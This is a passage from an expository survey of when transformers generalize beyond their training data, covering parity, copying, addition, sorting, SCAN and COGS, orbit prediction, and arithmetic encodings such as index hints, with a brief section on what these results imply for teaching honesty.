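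A rule can be hard to learn even if it involves only a few bits. In another of their tasks, the input specifies two or three positions in a list of bits, and the network has to combine the bits at those positions. The transformers learned to tell whether all of these bits were ones, and whether any were, for lists whose maximum length ranged from 16 to 64 bits. They did not learn to compute the parity of the same bits. A network that looks up only one of the positions can already improve its predictions for "all" or "any", but not for parity.

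Another rule is likely to be hard for the same reasons as parity if it has these features:

- Small changes almost anywhere in the input reverse the answer, so the network has to amplify tiny differences.
- A partly correct method scores no better than guessing, so training cannot improve it step by step.
- The answer depends on a running state that the network has to update many times, and the architecture has no loop to do this.
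- The training data has a limit, such as a largest count, below which an easier rule gives the same answers.

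## Copying, addition and sorting on longer inputs

Parity is an extreme case. Transformers learn many other rules from short inputs, and some also work on much longer ones. Their success on longer inputs depends on whether the method they learned relies on something that is true only of short inputs.

### Copying with and without repeats

When all the symbols in a string differ, a transformer can copy it by finding where the symbol it just wrote appears in the input, then writing the next one. This method doesn't depend on the length of the string. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to copy strings of up to 40 distinct symbols, and the networks copied strings of 50 perfectly.

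The method fails on strings with repeats, such as "a b a c", where a is followed first by b and then by c. Looking up the last two symbols would help here, because "b a" occurs only once, but longer strings can repeat longer runs. There are only 32 different runs of five bits, so every string of 37 bits or more repeats at least one of them. A network that looks up the last five bits could therefore do well on short strings and fail on long ones.

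A method that works for every string has to keep track of position, so that the fourth symbol of the copy is the fourth symbol of the input. If the input has *n* symbols followed by a separator, each symbol and its copy are *n* + 1 places apart, so the network has to look back a different distance for each length. When Zhou and colleagues used only two different symbols, which made repeats unavoidable, their networks failed on longer strings.

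### What one sum demands

Addition has the same problem with positions, and carries on top of it. This is how a person works out 386 + 614:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units | 6 + 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tens | 8 + 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Thousands | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A language model normally writes the answer to an addition problem from left to right, so it has to start with the first digit, which can depend on every digit of both numbers. For example, 386 + 614 is 1000, but if the second number were 613, the answer would be 999 and every digit would change.

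The network also has to pair up the right digits. In "386+614", the hundreds digits, 3 and 6, are four characters apart. In a sum of two ten-digit numbers, matching digits are eleven characters apart, so a network that has learned to look four characters back will add the wrong digits.

Random training sums rarely require a network to track a carry across many columns. A column passes on a carry it receives, without producing one of its own, only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. The chance that a carry crosses five given columns in a row is therefore only about 1 in 100,000. A network can get nearly every random sum right by checking only the nearest few columns, so it can learn this as a proxy rule for carrying.

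Zhou and colleagues tested both difficulties. Without markers to show which digits belong together, their transformers did no better than chance on sums only five symbols longer than any in training. With the markers, which a later section discusses, the networks could add longer random numbers whether they wrote the answer left to right or right to left. When a carry had to run through every column, only the networks that wrote the units first succeeded. Writing in that order makes each carry easy to recover from the previous column. For example, if the digits there were 6 and 4 and the network wrote 0, there must be a carry into the next column.

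Better training data also helped when the digits were in the usual left-to-right order. When Zhou and colleagues made long chains of carries as common as short ones in the training data, the networks generalized even to the hardest sums. This is good evidence that ambiguous data was part of the problem, because the proxy rule fails on the added examples.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) takes the argument about layout further. It argues that long chains of carries come from writing numbers in a line, not from multiplication itself. In school multiplication on a grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells. With a suitable layout, a model with just 321 parameters gave exact answers at 683 times its training length, although whoever chooses such a layout has already supplied a good part of the rule.

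### The RASP-L conjecture

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a general account of which tasks transformers can still do on inputs longer than those they were trained on. They wrote solutions in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Like a transformer, RASP-L has no loops. A program can compare two positions, or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

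"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, the solution can be written as a short RASP-L program, and the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training inputs.

Zhou and colleagues' results on seven tasks fitted the conjecture. They found short programs for counting from one number to another, identifying the most common symbol, copying distinct symbols and sorting, and transformers generalized to longer inputs on all four. They found no such programs for parity, addition or copying with repeated symbols, and transformers did not generalize on any of the three. Even on counting, a network trained on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all, while one trained on many lengths could handle sequences about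 twice as long.

The conjecture's weak point is the search for programs, because a researcher may fail to find a short program that exists. The conjecture needs to be more exact before anyone can test it properly.

### Programs that count

The more exact version uses C-RASP, a language built around counting. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far have some property. It can add and subtract these counts and compare the result with a fixed number. It can combine several such conditions with "and", "or" and "not", then count the positions where the combined condition holds.

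A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more ones than zeros with a single comparison. To check that brackets match and are never nested more than four deep, it subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones, and checks that the difference stays between zero and four and ends at zero. But C-RASP can't test whether a count is odd when the count can grow without limit. It also can't look up a symbol by its content, the way the method for copying distinct symbols does.

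According to the C-RASP hypothesis, transformers generalize to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that C-RASP can express. In 2025, Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealized learner that always picks the least complex transformer fitting all inputs up to a given length.

The hypothesis can separate tasks that look almost the same. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks in which the network has to recognize strings made of two blocks in any order. The blocks are "ab" and "bbaa" in the first task, and "ab" and "aabb" in the second. C-RASP can express only the first task, and transformers' accuracy on longer strings also differs sharply between the two.

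The first task is possible because of a pattern in the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. When this difference drops from 0 to −1, it has to go on to −2 before it can come back, so the steps from 0 to −1 and from −1 to −2 occur equally often. A program can check this by comparing two counts. In the second task, the difference may go back to 0 or on to 2 after rising to 1, so there is no such balance to check.

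### How long the training strings have to be

The idealized learner succeeds once its training strings are long enough, but that result doesn't specify how long is enough. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length in general, even if the program's size has a known limit and the program nests its counts only two deep.

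The proof turns any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of certain letters in it solve the equation. It compares this program with one that rejects every string. The two programs agree on all strings too short to contain a solution, and on all strings if there is no solution. If someone could compute a length by which any two different programs of a given size must disagree, they could check all strings up to that length and learn whether the equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can determine this for every equation, so no algorithm can compute such a length.

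This is an extreme form of the "one or three ones" problem, since two rules can agree up to a length that nobody can calculate in advance. But the theorem is about the worst case. Yang and colleagues note that for majority, the required length grows only with the square of the largest number in the program, provided the learner considers only programs that don't nest counts.

There is also a computable limit on how long the training strings need to be for programs that can add counts but not subtract them. Such a program can check whether a string has at least five ones, but not whether strings of arbitrary length have more ones than zeros. These programs can express the same rules as transformers that store every number with a fixed precision, as real computers do. The limit is exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case the training strings must be that long.

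*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* lowers the earlier estimate of how many examples this takes from an exponential of an exponential to a single exponential. It describes long strings in a compressed form, such as "a thousand a's, then a b". If two programs of this kind differ, they differ on some string with a short compressed description. There are exponentially many short descriptions, so that many examples are enough.

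The new estimate helps explain a puzzling result about parity. Suppose the task is to accept a string if it has an even number of ones and no more than *k* of them. C-RASP can express this by listing the allowed counts: zero, two, four, and so on up to *k*. The hypothesis therefore predicts that transformers will generalize to longer strings, but in experiments they fail even when *k* is only 50.

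The explanation may be that the list gets longer as *k* grows, so the estimated number of examples grows exponentially with *k*. *k* appears only once in the rule "more than *k* ones", and writing down a number takes few digits, so the estimate for this rule grows much more slowly. Transformers did generalize much better on it. The exponential figure is an upper limit on the examples needed, so the failures on parity are compatible with the hypothesis, but the figure doesn't prove that they had to happen. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any failure might mean that the training set was too small.

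Longer training strings can help far more than additional short ones. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies this trade-off for fixed-precision transformers. Such a transformer behaves like a machine that moves through a series of stages and never returns to one it has left, so it can't switch back and forth between odd and even. A string that ends before the machine reaches the last stage gives no information about what happens there.

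Suppose a machine reads random strings made from two letters and must move forward 15 times to reach its last stage, with a one-half chance of moving forward at each letter. Only about one in 33,000 strings of 15 letters takes it to the last stage, but 57% of strings of 30 letters do. By Henry and colleagues' formula, doubling the length of the training strings from 15 to 30 letters could reduce the error as much as using 19,000 times as many strings. Lengthening them further helps much less, because most strings already reach the last stage. The formula assumes an idealized learner, but the experiments on trained transformers supported its predictions.

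### Testing the theories

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP with six other theories on 16 tasks. They trained small transformers on inputs of sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes, more than any other theory. But the transformers failed on 10 of the tasks, so a theory that always predicted failure would have been right on 10, the same as the runner-up.

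Two of C-RASP's mistakes involve brackets with a limited nesting depth. C-RASP can easily express these tasks, as in the example above, but the transformers did not generalize on them. The third mistake involves a task where the network has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current symbol and report what came next, which is essentially the lookup used in copying. C-RASP can't express this task, but some transformers learned it and generalized up to size 256.

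Even the successes were inconsistent. Altabaa and colleagues tried 27 combinations of network size and position encoding, with five sets of initial weights each, and counted a task as solved if any of these networks solved it. Only 5 of the 27 combinations succeeded at the lookup task. For brackets nested to any depth, only one of the 135 networks worked at every size tested. So even a fairly accurate theory of what transformers can express isn't enough to predict what a particular training run will produce.

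### Two ways to sort the same numbers

Sorting can be written as a one-line program in RASP-L, and Zhou and colleagues' transformers generalized well on it. But training may not find a short program even when one exists. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same small transformer on the same data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights.

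Each input was a list of 16 different whole numbers, and the networks had to write them out from smallest to largest. The networks had two layers, although one is enough in principle. They had no position encodings, so they could not tie their method to particular places in the list. All of them reached 100% accuracy in training.

Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the attention step from the second layer. Some networks still sorted every list correctly, while the accuracy of others dropped to almost zero, with hardly any in between. The networks that still worked had learned a one-stage method that doesn't use the second layer's attention, and those that failed had learned a two-stage method that does. On lists longer than 16 items, the two-stage networks sorted almost perfectly and the one-stage networks failed.

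The difference comes from numbers that are close together. If 16 numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 256, neighbours in the sorted list are about 15 apart on average, and each number has only a 6% chance of being followed by the next whole number. That chance rises to 50% with 128 numbers, and with all 256 every gap is one. The one-stage networks could not sort even a run of 16 consecutive numbers. Random training lists almost never contain such runs, so this weakness did not show up in training.

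To find the next number, a one-stage network spreads its attention over about 3.6 candidates on average at the training length. Later parts of the network probably choose among them. When the list is eight times longer, the numbers are more crowded and the average rises to 8.7.

In the two-stage networks, the first attention step has only 1.5 candidates at the training length and 3.1 at eight times that length. In many of these networks, the first step alone can find the next number if it is exactly one higher than the current one, while the second step matters more when the gap is large.

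For gaps in between, the first step seems to set an upper limit on the numbers the second step attends to. If the current number is 250 and the first step attends to 270, the second step mostly attends to numbers between 250 and 270. Gatmiry and colleagues tested this by forcing the first step to attend to numbers they chose. When they chose a higher number, the second step usually attended to a higher number too, but rarely to one above their choice. Without this intervention, the second step attended mainly to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

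Small changes to the initial weights determined which method the networks learned. In one set of experiments, both layers started with random weights of typical size 0.01, and 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. When the typical size was raised to 0.013 in only the second layer, all of them did. When it was raised to 0.012 in only the first layer, none did. A layer with larger initial weights gets larger gradients, so it may learn the task before the other layer becomes useful.

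The size of the network also affected which method it learned. Networks that represented each symbol by 32 numbers all became two-stage, and those that used 80 all became one-stage. The wider networks had more capacity but learned the method that fails on longer lists. This may be because a wider network can tell close numbers apart with smaller weights, so it doesn't need the second stage.

The pattern reversed when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a closely related task, finding the smallest number in a list. The one-stage networks did better on longer lists. The two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the smallest, which happens more often as lists get longer. The one-stage networks had more trouble with repeated numbers, but this mattered less. Together, these results don't give developers a general reason to favour solutions that use more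 of the network.

In a third task, the network had to make change by always taking the largest coin that fits. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention step tended to do better when there were more kinds of coin, but the link was weaker and the networks did not split cleanly into two groups.

The number of attention steps in a solution is therefore a poor guide to whether it generalizes. Other measures of simplicity might do better. The two-stage sorting method, for example, uses more layers but has fewer candidates to choose from, so it could count as the simpler one. In sorting and minimum-finding, one could predict the results from whether the inputs on which a method fails become more common at greater lengths. Developers can check this only if they know which inputs those are. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether larger models trained on ordinary text also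 settle on one method or another depending on their initial weights.

### Frontier models on long sums and products

Small networks trained from scratch don't show what the best current models can do. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models in October 2026 on 220 sums and products. The three frontier models among them could reason in writing before they answered, and got the following numbers exactly right:

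| Model | Sums of 10 to 100 digits | Sums of 300 digits | Sums of 1,000 digits | Products of 2 to 20 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 120 of 120 |

Nine of Gemini's 13 errors occurred because it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens (pieces of text). GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made all their errors in complete answers that looked just like the correct ones. The wrong answers differed from the right ones in 1 to 637 digits.

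These sums also involve something close to exact copying, because a model has to read every digit of both numbers, in order, to answer correctly. There are few results on copying itself for models this recent.

Models have improved quickly at addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes on sums of 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code, which stayed accurate as the numbers got longer. A model that can run code only has to pass the numbers on correctly, and an ordinary program adds them.

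Much less is known about how well the newest models multiply without tools or written steps. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested this on five small open models with at most a few billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about frontier models. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56% of the products right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 93% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This suggests that the model tracks the rough size of the answer and whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than the digit itself. Similar models from the Llama and Gemma families showed no such pattern in their tens digits, so it is not a general feature of how networks multiply.

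A model that gets every test sum right may still fail on a longer one. Mohsenvand studied systems in which each step can read the earlier steps, as in written reasoning, and proved that for any finite set of tests, at least one such system passes them all but makes a mistake on a longer problem. In the proof, the earlier steps slightly influence each new one, and this influence grows with the number of steps until it changes an answer.

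Mohsenvand avoided the problem by limiting what each step can read. He trained a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to do arithmetic on a grid while seeing only three cells at a time. There are 2,446 possible views, so he could test the model on every one. It was right on all of them, which guarantees that it carries out its steps correctly on numbers of any length. It then solved all 220 problems, while the original version had solved at most 23. The guarantee depends on conventional code that decides which cells the model sees and where its answers go, and that code was written by someone who already knows how to do arithmetic.

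## New combinations and underlying laws

An input can fall outside a network's training distribution even if it is no longer than the training examples. It may combine familiar parts in a new way, or it may come from a new task that depends on a law the network did not need for predicting its training data.

### A verb that would not combine

The best-known test of new combinations is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. For example, the answer to "jump opposite left and walk thrice" is

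LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

"Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" means doing something three times.

Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best design got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy, so these networks could recombine familiar pieces.

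The researchers then removed every combination containing "jump" from the training data, which still included "jump" on its own and all the commands for walking, running and looking. On commands such as "jump twice", the best design was right 1.2% of the time. In the same test with "turn left", the figure was 90%. The action for turning left also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the networks had practice using it, whereas the jump action occurred only in the answer to a one-word command.

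When "jump" appears only by itself in the training data, the data fits both the rule that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does and the rule that it always stands alone. Adding combined "jump" commands, which rule out the second rule, helped only gradually, though 8 would have been enough for someone who had grasped that "jump" is a verb. With 8 in the training data, the best network got 38% of the remaining combined "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88%.

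Even the successes were inconsistent. One network that did well on "turn left" gave the right answer to "jump right and turn left twice" but not to "jump right and turn left".

### Variety matters more than quantity

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. Later work showed that the scores were low partly because the test contains so few verbs.

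Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, added new verbs to SCAN that behave just like "walk", without enlarging the training set. Although "jump" still appeared only on its own in training, transformers and recurrent networks now came close to perfect accuracy on the "jump" test. But the networks struggled when most of the new verbs appeared in only one or a few different commands.

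A plausible explanation is that a network can easily learn the behaviour of three verbs one by one, but with dozens of verbs a general rule is easier to learn, and the network can then more easily treat "jump" as one more verb. Patel and colleagues also found, consistent with this explanation, that as they added verbs, the list of numbers that represents "jump" inside the network moved closer to those of the other verbs. The added verbs may therefore have changed which rule was simpler for the network, even though they supplied no examples of the combinations in the test.

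The effect could be fragile. When Patel and colleagues trained a transformer on 50 verbs and then continued training all its weights on the original SCAN data, it generalized very poorly. When they froze most of the weights and adjusted only the parts that represent individual words, it generalized almost perfectly.

Whole phrases show the same pattern. In the COGS test, networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Transformers originally scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence but 16–35% on new combinations, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026). In one of the hardest cases, the training data contains sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but phrases like "the cake on the plate" never appear as the subject. The network then has to translate "The pizza in the oven burned."

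Some researchers consider this test unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that such phrases can be subjects. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) reply that people routinely understand subjects with a structure they have never encountered. They added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, one after another, and measured accuracy on the same test.

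| Training sentences (each row adds to the one above) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Original kinds of phrase | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects only | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

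The first row already includes 60% more sentences of the original kinds, which made no real difference. Adding verb tenses doesn't make noun phrases more varied, and its small effect is well within the variation between training runs. The gains therefore came mainly from more varied noun phrases.

Moisio and colleagues also built 120 versions of SCAN of roughly equal size. With more variety, accuracy on a held-out verb and on held-out sentence patterns rose in much the same way, from at most about 3% to between 60% and 90%. This is good evidence against the common view that transformers are inherently worse at recombining structures than words. But once there were plenty of verbs, adding 90 new verb-phrase patterns lowered accuracy on the held-out verb from 93% to 76%, probably because each verb and pattern then had fewer examples.

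Images give a similar result. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found that whether vision models handle new combinations depends on the diversity of the training data, not just the amount. Two widely used pretrained models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance but were far from solving the problem reliably.

### Better training and larger models

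In their first paper, Lake and Baroni suggested training networks on many related tasks to teach them a general skill of combining parts. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they did this with a constantly changing stream of tasks and reported that a network could become about as systematic as people.

Large language models can also solve SCAN with the right prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) showed a version of GPT-3 how to break a command into shorter ones and solve those in order. It got 99.7% of commands right on the part of SCAN that requires longer action sequences, compared with 16% when the prompt showed worked solutions without breaking up the command. The prompt's example translations covered the meaning of every SCAN command word, so they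 supplied much of the rule.

Training on SCAN alone is less successful, even with larger models. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compared two ways of training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce the correct answer piece by piece, while in reinforcement learning it writes several complete answers and gets a reward for correct ones.

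Llama's accuracy on longer action sequences rose from 12% with supervised training to 23% with the better of two reward schemes, and on COGS it rose from 81% to 84%. When Fu and Liu counted a question as solved if any of many attempts was right, the advantage of reinforcement learning largely disappeared. The training seems mostly to have made the model choose correct answers that were already among its likely ones. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current frontier systems.

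Pretrained models also make the tests harder to interpret. Moisio and colleagues cite work showing that such models have no trouble with phrases like "the pizza in the oven" as subjects, but these phrases are common in ordinary English text, so the combination is not new to the models.

### Combining models with separate skills

Developers can combine several networks instead of relying on one network to combine its skills. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale, 2026) proves when this approach works for models that write their output one symbol at a time.

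Suppose a base model copies a string, model 1 also copies but changes A to B, and model 2 copies but changes C to D. The combined model gives each possible next symbol a probability proportional to

*p*₀ × (*p*₁/*p*₀) × (*p*₂/*p*₀),

where *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities from the base model, model 1 and model 2. When the input letter is A, model 2 behaves exactly like the base model, so its fraction is 1 and model 1 determines the output. The combined model therefore turns CAT into DBT, although neither specialist would do so.

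The proof requires that each position in the output belong to at most one specialist, and that every other specialist match the base model there. The outputs at one specialist's positions must also be statistically independent of the outputs elsewhere. If model 2 changed A to C instead, both specialists would change the same position, and the combined model would output B and C about equally often.

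Independence is too strict a requirement for something like a trigonometry proof, where each step depends on earlier ones. Kumar and colleagues show that the method still works if each specialist applies its skill in one stretch of the solution and matches the base model everywhere else. The stretches must not overlap, and the text so far must determine which skill comes next. If these conditions hold and each specialist still works on longer problems, the combined model does too.

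These are demanding assumptions. The theorem assumes, without proving it, that a specialist trained on problems that need only its own skill will behave correctly on problems that need several. The theorem also does not obviously cover SCAN's hardest case. In "jump twice", one word determines the action and the other how often it occurs, so both affect the same part of the output.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

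Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, which also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

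To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe. Unlike a linear probe, it does not try to read information from the network's activations. It tests what the network does when it learns something new:

1. The researchers choose a state, a set of facts that would determine the answers if the network had learned the law. For orbits, these are the relative positions and velocities of the bodies and their masses.
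2. They invent a small task whose answers depend only on the state, and fine-tune a copy of the network on it, which means training it a little further. Each orbit task had 100 examples.
3. They record the copy's answers on new inputs.
4. They repeat this with many invented tasks, and check whether inputs with similar states consistently get similar answers and inputs with different states get different ones.

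Across 100 such tasks, the orbit network did poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. For our own solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five random samples and got five different formulas. In these formulas, *r* is the distance and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses.

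| Sample | Force is proportional to |
| --- | --- |
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The same method recovered Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple predictor that had access to the true state.

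The formulas probably don't describe laws that the network contains, because the search program always returns a formula, even for predictions that follow no law. The comparison also slightly favored the simple predictor, which received each planet's mass directly. The network could not work out the mass from positions, because a planet's own mass barely affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this advantage by including two correct force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and it still did not recover the law.

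Experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what a network may learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of millions of games, and the networks' preferred next move was legal more than 99% of the time. But after fine-tuning on tasks about the board, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. A network can predict a legal move from the list of legal moves alone, so the list works as a proxy for the whole board.

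The networks had still learned a good deal about the board. A transformer trained on Othello games reached 96% accuracy on the new task of saying which colour had more pieces, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

### From ellipses to forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every interval as a separate symbol. The network starts training with no information about which intervals are close together, so it has to learn this from data.

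Vafa and colleagues' network had learned positions only roughly. When Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to its symbols, they could recover the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds of points. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate accurate distances, and the force depends on distance.

Using fewer intervals helps. In a simpler test with one coordinate, the remaining error followed the formula

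1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15,

where *V* is the number of intervals and *D* the amount of training data. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. But wide intervals also make predictions less precise.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. The network uses its own predictions to make further ones, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. They fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to correct for errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than intervals for every amount of training data they tried.

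The network still did not represent force precisely until they also limited how far back it could look. By Newton's laws, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A planet's acceleration depends only on its current position, so two successive positions are enough to predict the next one. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to check which quantities each network represented.

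| Positions the network can see | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The same kind of network, trained on the same kind of data, represented either Newton's quantities or Kepler's depending on one setting. The network that saw 100 positions also predicted more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Developers who chose between the two by accuracy would have picked the one that represented force less precisely.

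The reply does not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues did not use the inductive bias probe, so they have not shown that their network would apply Newton's law to a new task. Their problem was also easier, because every sun had the same mass. If the mass varied, the network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly the sun pulls. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, so it is unclear whether such repairs are available when nobody knows the rule.

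### Prediction and the concept of honesty

The orbit studies weaken one argument for optimism about honesty, that a language model probably already has the concept because it helps the model predict text. Newton's law generated all the orbit data, yet a network could predict that data extremely well without having the law in a form that fine-tuning could readily use. Good prediction is therefore not enough to show that a network has a particular concept.

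The inductive bias probe also resembles how developers might try to teach honesty. Both start with a network that already predicts well and train it further on a limited number of correct answers. If the network groups situations by what people would say next, much as the Othello networks grouped boards by their legal moves, this further training could teach it a proxy for honesty. Neither Vafa and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues discuss honesty, so this is only an analogy.

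It also leaves out an important advantage of language models. The orbit data contained only positions and time steps, and a network had to infer force from them. Human text discusses honesty explicitly, so a language model has much more direct evidence of honesty than the orbit network had of gravity.

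## Whether the repairs require knowing the rule in advance

Liu and colleagues could repair the orbit network because they already knew Newton's law. Researchers have also repaired many of the failures on addition and parity, and some of the repaired networks can add very long numbers after training only on short ones. The implications for teaching values depend on how much of the rule the researchers had to supply.

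### Showing the network which digits match

Index hints are markers in the text that show a network which digits to add together. With a letter before each digit and zeros to fill the gaps, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = a0b7c0d2, and the network can match digits by their letters.

Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with reversed answers, so that the network wrote the units digit first. Once the training sums went beyond 40 digits, most of their networks added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through every column.

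Index hints double the length of the text, and the network has to write them in its answer too. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, put the same information into the position encoding instead. Normally every symbol has its own position number, but here matching digits share one. With the answer 0702 written backwards, the example looks like this:

| Symbol | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
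| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

During training the numbering starts at a random point, so the network also practises with the high position numbers that long sums will need. One-layer transformers trained on sums of up to 10 digits could add 70-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy. Training on up to 20 digits extended this to 135 digits, and training on up to 30 extended it to 200, the longest in that test.

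In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used a similar method, which numbers the digits of each number starting from the units. Their networks, trained on numbers of at most 20 digits, reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

Cho and colleagues describe their method as injecting the known structure of the task into the network. But that structure is only part of the rule. The network still had to learn from examples that 3 and 9 make 12, and when to carry.

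Other encodings assume less about the task. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) draws position values at random from a wide range, and applies the same method to copying, addition, sorting and SCAN. This can expose the network during training to the position values used in long inputs, but it doesn't show the network which digits belong together.

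### Writing out the steps

A network can also write down its intermediate results. For 4738 + 2965, it might write these lines before the answer:

| Column | Written line |
| --- | --- |
| Units | 8 + 5 + 0 = 13, write 3, carry 1 |
| Tens | 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, write 0, carry 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 9 + 1 = 17, write 7, carry 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, write 7, carry 0 |

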